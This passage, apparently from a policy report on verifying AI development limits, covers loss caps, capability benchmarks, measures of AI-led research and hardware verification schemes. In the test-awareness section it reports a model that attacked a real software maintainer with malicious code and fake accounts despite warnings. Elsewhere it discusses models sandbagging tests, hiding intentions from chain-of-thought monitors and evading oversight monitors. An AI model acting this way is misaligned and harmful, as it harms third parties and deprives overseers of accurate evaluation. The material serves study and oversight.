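GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

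Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's published curve also shows loss barely changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done little to slow the company until early 2026.

Ivanov estimated how quickly capability would grow under a fixed loss. He took 19 models that reason at length before answering, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its loss, adjusted for the tokeniser. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would continue under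 a cap (interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov is not sure that this result applies to the leading laboratories. If it does, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because a laboratory that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and people into other methods. He adds that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowdown.

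The OpenAI study of chains of thought gives some support to Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. A model with this skill could more easily hide its intentions from a monitor. Lower pretraining loss also weakens monitoring, because it improves the reasoning a model can do without writing it down, so neither way of making a model more capable is clearly safe.

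### Whether to adopt it anyway

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as it stands, though they prefer other ways of pacing AI. They consider a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. This would create an overhang of unused algorithms, but a somewhat smaller one than a cap on all capabilities would, because companies could keep using new ideas in post-training. They would like the proposal much better if it also limited algorithmic research.

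They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even smarter systems despite the cap. They treat this as a reason to add further limits. They think the main risk of starting with loss is that it might displace better measures, but that a working standard would probably make those measures easier to add.

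Their support depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether companies have complied, and Pachocki does not name one. OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, did not name one either in an essay of 30 November. They wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either essay.

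Kaplan wants to track general capability together with how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers, and to support outside evaluators who audit the laboratories. Kaplan describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial, and says the science of alignment is not yet solid enough to derive a limit from.

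## Measuring what models can do and how much research they do

Kaplan's comparison of loss with ability suggests testing the finished model instead. The test result reflects everything that contributed to the model's ability, including reinforcement learning and better algorithms. But it also depends on which tasks the testers chose, how hard they tried to get good work out of the model and, increasingly, whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

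### Benchmarks, indices and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, so p = 0.80. The questions are a sample of those the testers could have asked, and the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If an agreement set its limit at 82%, this test could not show whether the model exceeded it. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 6,100 questions. Even then, the interval would account only for chance variation in the choice of questions, not for mistakes in the answer key or a poorly prompted model.

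One benchmark can't compare models from different years, because old models fail nearly all of a hard test and new ones pass nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method places models and benchmarks on one scale and can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. In its usual form,

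expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates every other model relative to them. Those two models came out nearly 14 months apart, so the frontier moved by about 1.5 points a month. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with bounds of 151.5 and 158.4. That range equals about four and a half months of progress. Ranges are much wider for models with fewer test results, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scores 145.3, with bounds of 139.5 and 152.5.

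A model's score also depends on which benchmarks are used. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version, according to oaoage, but 146.8 on Epoch AI's. It would therefore exceed a limit of 148 on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch AI's.

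A time horizon is easier to interpret, because its unit is human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave 13 models 170 software and research tasks, which took skilled people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. For each model, they fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues randomly resampled the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitted the curve each time.

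The resulting intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. That is about 14 months of progress even at the faster recent pace of one doubling every four months, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

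The parties would also have to agree on whose working time to use. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model with a 50-minute horizon based on the contractors' times would have a horizon of 3 to 10 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

The parties would also need to fix the success rate at which they measure the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. This implies a logistic slope (β) of about 0.6, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would still complete about 18% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. Those occasional successes may matter more than the average to someone worried about cyberattacks.

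### Four sources of error

**Saturation.** A benchmark stops measuring progress once the best models get nearly everything right. Understanding AI, a newsletter, shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Gains in capability are also harder to see when scores are already high. Under the formula above, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%.

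Time horizons have the same problem, because long tasks are expensive to build and check. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip) put the longest measured horizon at 12 hours and noted that this was near the maximum METR could measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models. Kwa and colleagues' whole study used 2,529 hours of human attempts. Having three people attempt each of ten tasks that take a working month would require about 5,000 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

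**Contamination.** If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model can answer them from memory. If a tenth of the questions leaked and the model would otherwise get 70% right, its score would rise to 73%. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason. Contamination is the only one of the four errors that makes a model look more capable than it is. A developer trying to stay under a limit would have no reason to cause it, but it could still lead to a false accusation of exceeding it.

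**Under-elicitation.** Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, where high elicitation means optimising the model's prompts, its tools and the software that runs it as an agent. The number of attempts also matters. The model that completes 18% of day-long tasks would have an 86% chance of completing one at least once in ten tries, if the tries were independent. A tester who allows one try can therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do with ten.

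Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied how models behave in hacking tasks this autumn, it switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. A foreign inspector with only a customer's account could not switch them off.

**Test awareness.** A model that recognises a test may behave differently or underperform on purpose. An accident in July 2026 gave UK AISI an unusually good opportunity to study this. While AISI was testing hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model had described real people as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (23 October 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

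In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model uses to continue a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

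After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 4% to 30%. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would cause harm.

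Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement in newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

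These experiments measured how models behave rather than what they are able to do. They still matter for a capability limit, because a model that can detect a test could fail it on purpose. Its developer could also train it to give wrong answers to certain kinds of question. Crude cheating would be easy to spot on a four-option multiple-choice test. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score far below that would show that the model could identify the right answers and was avoiding them. But a drop from 80% to 75% would take only 25 extra mistakes in 500 questions and would look like an ordinary result.

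### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the model has not seen the problems before. A model may fail because a problem is too hard, but also because the tester used a poor prompt or stopped too early, or because the model was holding back. Its real ability could therefore be higher than its measured ability, and the test gives little indication of how much higher.

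This is awkward for an agreement that sets a maximum. With a limit of 150 index points, a reliable score of 155 would be good evidence of a breach, but a score of 145 would be much weaker evidence of compliance. The party with the most to gain from a low score also knows best how to get good work out of the model.

The lower bound can also rise after the test. Users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools, and then the same weights can do more than they could during the test. An agreement would have to specify whether the developer must retest old models, and whether a model that was legal at release can later become illegal.

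Testers can narrow the gap between a model's test score and its ability in two ways, though neither gives a firm upper bound on that ability. If they have the weights, they can train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that the ability was already there. They can also pay independent teams for each task the teams get the model to complete.

Safety tests have a similar weakness. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that bound assumes that the model acts the same way outside the test, which the AISI results put in doubt.

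### How much of the research AI does

A Verifier could look at the work models already do inside AI companies instead of testing them on set tasks. If AI is doing most of the research to develop its successors, progress may soon speed up, regardless of benchmark results.

Anthropic published such a measure in September 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic listed about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

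The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at the collaboration level or higher, and none was at AL5.

With 15,000 tasks, sampling error is probably small compared with errors in the ratings. At least 64% of the work was collaborative but not led by Claude. If the rater had placed a tenth of that work one level too low, the true share led by Claude would be about 32%. An outside team could check for such errors by rating a few hundred of the tasks itself. A developer's model may also be biased when it grades its own contribution, although it is hard to guess in which direction.

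The weights need a precise definition too. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Suppose a set of tasks would take people 100 hours without AI, and AI now leads 26 hours' worth of them with only two hours of human supervision. AI's share is 26% if tasks are weighted by the hours people would need without AI, but less than 3% (2 out of 76) if they are weighted by the hours people actually spend. The second measure can stay low even as AI takes over more work.

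OpenAI instead measures how often its agents succeed. It estimates that between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks they completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so some of the improvement may come from staff learning what to delegate.

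That effect could be large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 25% of complex coding for inference. If checks grew from 10% to 50% of a workload made up of these two jobs, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents did not improve.

The two companies are measuring different things.

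| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work counted | Model-development tasks, weighted by human working time | Research tasks that staff delegated to agents |
| What counts as AI's work | AI does most of the task under supervision | An agent finishes without anyone stepping in |
| Result | 26% in August | 46% in October, for tasks of two to four hours |
| Source of the ratings | Partly Claude | The company's own estimate |

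The two percentages can't be ranked, because a laboratory can have a higher completion rate but less automation. If a laboratory delegates 20 of its 100 tasks to AI and gets 10 back finished, its completion rate is 50%, but AI has done only 10% of its work. If another delegates 80 of its 100 tasks and gets 32 back finished, its completion rate is only 40%, but AI has done 32% of its work. A stricter definition could also change the result. If Anthropic counted only unsupervised work, its 26% would fall to zero, because none of the work was at AL5.

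Both measures treat research as an amount of work, yet a few good ideas can matter more than thousands of routine tasks. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its staff credited those ideas to people, but they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A measure based on working hours would hardly register that change. Anthropic has tried testing research judgement directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude's score on this test rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

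A high AI share of research work also does not guarantee faster progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity because research has many other bottlenecks. The alternative is to measure the speed-up directly, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. Using a capability index, METR found progress at about 1.9 times the earlier pace, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

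### Amodei's speed limit

The most prominent proposal that would need these measures is Amodei's speed limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it as the fourth of five principles Amodei wants in AI legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and wider pacing. The speed limit relies mainly on a 60-to-90-day wait before new models are used in AI research, which is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

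A wait limits the speed of the feedback loop in which each model builds the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four new models a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would allow 26. But a wait doesn't limit how much each model improves on the last. If four models each gained 10 index points, they would add 40 points in a year, more than twice the recent pace.

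To apply the wait, a Verifier would have to know when each model was finished, what counts as a new model rather than an update, and whether anyone used a model for research before the wait ended. The records would have to include unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

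Regulators would also need to decide when self-improvement counts as "full". AL5 is the natural threshold on Anthropic's scale, but a developer could keep its AL5 share at zero by having an engineer approve every result without reading it. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. A count of tasks would not show what the engineer did before approving the fix, which determines whether a person supervised the work.

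A limit on AI-led work would apply earlier, perhaps at 50%. Anthropic's figure rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. At that rate, a rating error of six points would shift the estimated date of reaching the limit by about six weeks. There may not be much time to settle the definitions. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

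Anthropic also reports how it oversees its agents. One system checks actions before the agents carry them out. In August it reviewed over a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Another system reviews finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination and passes on the 50 or so highest-priority ones for human review.

A low rate of blocked actions might mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations. To tell which, an inspector would need to estimate the monitor's detection probability, for instance by planting known violations and counting how many it catches. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a separate, concerning incident at Anthropic in which the monitor that reviews finished work would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

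Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents all of these figures as a snapshot to inform the public, and the company plans to let outside evaluators check them. The figures were not designed as limits. If they were used that way, staff would have a reason to describe work as collaborative even when they would credit it to Claude today.

### Limiting capabilities or inputs

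Unlike a limit on chips or operations, a capability limit doesn't become obsolete when algorithms improve. If an agreement bans models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a model with that ability violates it no matter how little compute its developer used to train it. A government can also understand such a limit without knowing anything about how AI works.

Nobody can test a model until it exists. By then the developer has the weights, and an inspector can only object to their use. Testing also has risks, as AISI discovered when a model it was examining attacked outsiders. A rival state testing the model would need enough access to elicit its full ability, and would learn a lot about it.

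Inputs are easier than capabilities to check from outside. A developer hiding 10,000 chips must also hide their electricity use, cooling and purchase records, but may be able to hide a capability just by changing a prompt. Measurements of inputs can also be more precise. A 30% uncertainty in an operation count is equivalent to two or three months of algorithmic progress, while the uncertainty is about four and a half months for Gemini 3 Pro's index score and 14 months for Opus 4.5's time horizon. But even an exact operation count can fail to identify a dangerous model if its developer has found a much better way to train.

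The parties could combine the two by limiting inputs and using capability tests only to tighten the limits. If a model trained within the rules was unexpectedly good at hacking or AI research, they would lower the permitted computing power or lengthen the waiting period. Because a poor score would never loosen the limits, a developer would gain no extra allowance by making its model fail, though it could still hide an ability that would have led to a tighter limit. This approach suits capability tests, since a high score is much better evidence than a low one. However, honest developers whose models really are weak would be unable to prove it and would remain under a stricter limit than necessary.

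## Checking declared workloads without seeing their contents

Any limit on how chips may be used depends on the developer's own record of what the chips did. An inspector could check that record by reading the code, data and weights, but no developer would show those to a rival. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the record while keeping that material secret.

Most of these schemes use hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Anyone with the file can recompute its hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, and the smallest change to the file produces a different hash. A developer that hands over a hash has therefore committed itself to a file without revealing it, and can't substitute another file later.

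### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a design that much of the later work builds on. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it. The timing has to be random so that the developer can't load harmless weights just beforehand. In Shavit's calculations, each chip makes a copy about once every ten days.

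The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The Verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that accounts for each hash.

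To test a transcript, the Verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. If the developer's checkpoint after k more steps is W and the repeat gives W′, the segment passes when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the match threshold. Suppose a run took 100,000 steps and the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Repeating three of the 100 segments would take 3% as much computing as the original run.

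The repeat takes place in a trusted cluster, a small group of chips cut off from outside networks. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier supply and guard the chips, so that it can trust the result, while the Prover controls everything that leaves the room. The cluster could report as little as "pass" or "fail".

A dishonest developer would try to write a false transcript that passes verification. It could present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous run produced. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known program from a short seed. A developer could also write training code that overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of training, that the data came in a verifiably random order, and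 that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models do.

Nobody has proved that such checks catch every false transcript. Shavit hopes that verifiers will keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to check because the model generates its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to the data or randomise its order in advance. This matters more now than in 2023 because so much capability comes from reinforcement learning.

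Another gap in the scheme is that AI chips can also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell these from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the Verifier could check only the rest.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues combine this kind of re-computation with other sources of evidence in six layers. If fully built, each layer could in principle be enough to verify an agreement on its own.

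Security features inside the chips give the most complete view because they can record code and data directly. But the Verifier must then trust whoever designed and manufactured the chips, which would be hard for Washington if the chips are Huawei's, or for Beijing if they are Nvidia's. With network taps, which read the data passing between machines, and physical sensors such as power meters, the Verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chips, and both sides can inspect the devices. However, the Verifier has to infer what the chips did from network traffic and physical measurements.

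The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A whistleblower programme works only if at least one person who knows about a violation is willing to report it. Interviews can work even if nobody is willing to report it, as long as some of those involved are bad liars. Intelligence agencies don't need the Prover's cooperation, but other countries may not believe what they report.

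The layers can compensate for one another's limits. Re-computation can show that a declared training run took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power meters can show how busy the chips were, though not what they were computing, so a Verifier with both can check the declared work and then whether it accounts for all the chips' time.

Staff also help protect the equipment. A state that wanted to defeat the chips' security features would need specialists to find a flaw, technicians to exploit it and officials to approve the plan, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its early Gemini models. Fewer people may need to know about a violation as AI agents take over more of the research. The six layers are also not all independent, because one small, loyal and well-guarded team might defeat all three human ones.

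The layers rely on a handful of instruments. The readiness column draws mainly on Baker and colleagues.

| Instrument | Input | Output | False readings | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted re-computation cluster | Code, data and checkpoints | Match or mismatch | Rounding differences can look like cheating or conceal it | Needs a site that both sides can secure, and better tests for false transcripts |
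| Network tap | Data on a cable | Hashes or samples of the data | Forbidden results can hide in innocent traffic | Simplest at the edge of a data centre, hardest between chips |
| Chip telemetry | Power use, temperature and similar readings | An estimate of how much work the chips did, or what kind | Inefficient work can look like undeclared work | Meters exist, but interpreting them needs research |
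| Interconnect limit | A cap on data passing between groups of chips | No reading, but large training runs become impractical | Training that communicates rarely can get through | Proposed, with no settled way to confirm how chips were connected |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted models and tests | A signed result | A stolen key can sign a false result | On sale, but probably not safe against a state |
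| Tamper-evident enclosure | Physical interference | An intact or broken seal | A repair can break a seal, and a forger can restore one | Nuclear inspectors use tamper-evident cameras, but tamper-proof versions are much harder |

### Network taps

The most developed design for a tap covers the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving. The Verifier receives the hashes, while the Prover keeps the data. The Verifier can later choose some hashes, and the Prover must deliver the matching data to a secure facility that replays the computation.

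A developer might train a forbidden model inside the building and smuggle it out in ordinary traffic. If it hid one bit in the timing of each packet, on a link carrying a million packets a second, it could export about 11 gigabytes a day, or a 100-gigabyte model in nine days. To prevent this, the gateway changes the timing of packets and overwrites the parts of their headers that a sender can choose freely. It uses random numbers that the two parties generate together, so neither can plant a message in them.

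The Prover needs protection too, because the Verifier could use the gateway to spy. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without processing it, gives the Prover its own copy of the outgoing hashes. The Prover can recompute them and confirm that nothing else has left. Neither side has to trust a processor the other built.

The gateway catches the results of undeclared work as they leave the building, but not the work itself. Somebody must also make sure the building has no other cable or radio link. Cankaya and colleagues leave open how to stop people from hiding messages in the prompts that customers send in.

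Taps inside the data centre would reveal more, but they would have to handle far more data. A link between servers might carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap there could store only samples. Connections between individual chips are about ten times faster and use proprietary parts that engineers would have to redesign. Baker and colleagues say that even with good samples, working out whether a cluster ran only the declared program is "an unsolved problem".

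### Power meters and limits on connections

Power meters are simple, but a chip's power use does not directly show how many operations it performs. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%.

One method is to estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the developer had been efficient. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the Verifier assumes 50% utilisation but the developer achieves only 40%, the declared work will account for 80% of those hours. The developer would then have to explain the other 20% despite having done nothing wrong.

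If the Verifier assumes 40% efficiency and the developer secretly reaches 50%, the declared work will appear to account for all the chip-hours. The developer will actually have 1.44 million chip-hours to spare, enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, which is more than twice the threshold above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming high efficiency and helping honest developers achieve it, though this would mean giving engineering advice to a rival. The Verifier could also compare the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared program.

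Coarser readings might at least distinguish training a model from running it for customers. That would be enough for some simple rules, but training can also involve running a model, either to generate synthetic data or to produce attempts for reinforcement learning, so part of a training run could pass as serving customers.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips avoids the need to interpret readings. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into "fixed sets", groups whose connections to one another are too slow for large-scale training. Suppose each group could send only one gigabit a second to the others. A group answering customers at 100,000 tokens a second would need less than a fifth of that, even with the roughly 200 bytes of packaging per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume. In ordinary training, the groups would have to exchange updates for the whole model at every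 step. For a model with 10^11 weights at two bytes each, one exchange would take 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges would take five years.

But if a developer found a way to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the same exchanges would take less than four days. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such methods can withstand a determined opponent, partly because distributed training is likely to improve.

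### Enclaves and enclosures

A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs an agreed program on encrypted data. The Prover supplies a model, the Verifier supplies secret test questions, and neither sees the other's input. The chip signs the result with a private key to show that it came from the agreed program. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of secure enclaves, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

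The signature is only as reliable as the chip's security. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Those products protect ordinary customers, but a treaty would give governments a reason to attack chips they own and can take apart. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory.

An enclosure can make physical attacks harder. The simpler kind shows inspectors that somebody has opened it. Scher and Thiergart also describe a design in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip, with an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This would stop a cheat immediately rather than at the next inspection, but a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip for no reason.

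### Why an honest re-run doesn't match

Re-computation is harder to judge because the same program often gives different answers. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations, which can vary between runs. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding the 2 to 256 gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these discrepancies but does not remove them.

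The order of addition depends on the chip and its software. It can even depend on how many customers' requests the chip is processing at once (*DiFR*, 2025). The resulting differences can accumulate until two honest runs produce models with different weights and behaviour (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026).

The length of the recomputed segment matters. Two full training runs with different random starting weights end in different but equally valid models, so a checker has no single correct result to compare against. A few steps from an agreed starting point, on agreed data, should give the same result each time, apart from rounding noise. *SciCheck* (2026) uses short segments for this reason. In experiments with both training and inference, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that errors stayed small but grew with the length of the segment.

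Shorter segments need more storage. If each checkpoint takes up five terabytes, saving one every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run requires 500 terabytes. Saving one every 100 steps requires five petabytes.

### Setting the threshold

To choose ε, a Verifier would run many honest segments twice, on every permitted combination of chips and software, and record how far apart the results were. It would do the same with known ways of cheating. Suppose honest repeats differ by 1.0 on average, in some convenient unit, and cheating segments by 1.4. If both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the choice looks like this:

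| Threshold ε | Honest segments flagged | Cheating segments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.3 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.00003% | 84% |

If the Verifier set the threshold so that it almost never accused an honest developer, it would miss most cheating of this kind. The Verifier can narrow the honest range by using shorter segments or by requiring everyone to use the same software. It has much less control over the third column, because a cheat will look for a method that the Verifier hasn't tested.

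Measuring how often honest results trigger false alarms takes a lot of work on its own. To calibrate a check for hardware faults, *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) used 20,000 fault-free multiplications of large matrices. Even if none of 20,000 honest results crosses a threshold, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 0.015%, at 95% confidence. A Verifier making a million comparisons would have to be ready for 150 false alarms.

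Engineers who only want software to work on different machines can set a loose error threshold. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a threshold as tight as 10^-6 flags tiny differences, and recommends choosing one that suits the final task. This would be risky for a treaty, because a developer could use any difference too small to affect the task as cover for a violation.

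### Exact matching

The alternative is to require the re-run's output to match the original exactly. Recent experiments suggest that this can work for inference if both runs use the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) got identical outputs in 100% of tests on the same type of Nvidia chip, including on separate machines, but in 0% of tests between an A100 and an H100. Faulty memory had also caused mismatches until the developers switched on error correction. *Calibrating the Checksum* repeated 44 kinds of calculation on a single Nvidia T4, and all 44 matched to the last bit, though the paper warns against assuming the same of other hardware.

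These results imply that the false alarm rate is low when the Verifier and Prover use the same type of chip, but too high to be useful when they don't. A Verifier could buy the Prover's type of chip for its trusted cluster, but it would then rely on hardware it may suspect of hidden flaws.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents software that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips without needing the same chip the developer used. The developer must record enough detail about how it ran the model, and its own software must avoid operations whose order changes unpredictably. The developer doesn't have to switch on the settings that make results repeatable but slow the chips down.

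Cankaya argues for exact checks mainly because approximate ones could miss cheating. Chips process customers' requests in batches, and a developer could slip an undeclared request into a batch of declared ones. The declared answers would still be correct apart from slight differences in rounding, which an approximate check would ignore as noise. With an exact check, those differences could serve as evidence, because the pattern of rounding is characteristic of the hardware and software that produced it.

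Emulation may be too slow for anything but small samples. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating an AI chip has an overhead of around 10,000-fold. Baker and colleagues suggest running models with whole numbers instead, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. They also think that keeping the records needed for a re-run would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running the model.

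Training can be repeated exactly, though this is harder. Google trained its first Gemini models on its own chips, using fully deterministic infrastructure. Where developers use a mix of chips and software, *DiFR* predicts that Verifiers will still need statistical matching for inference, and the same is probably true of training.

### How soon and at what cost

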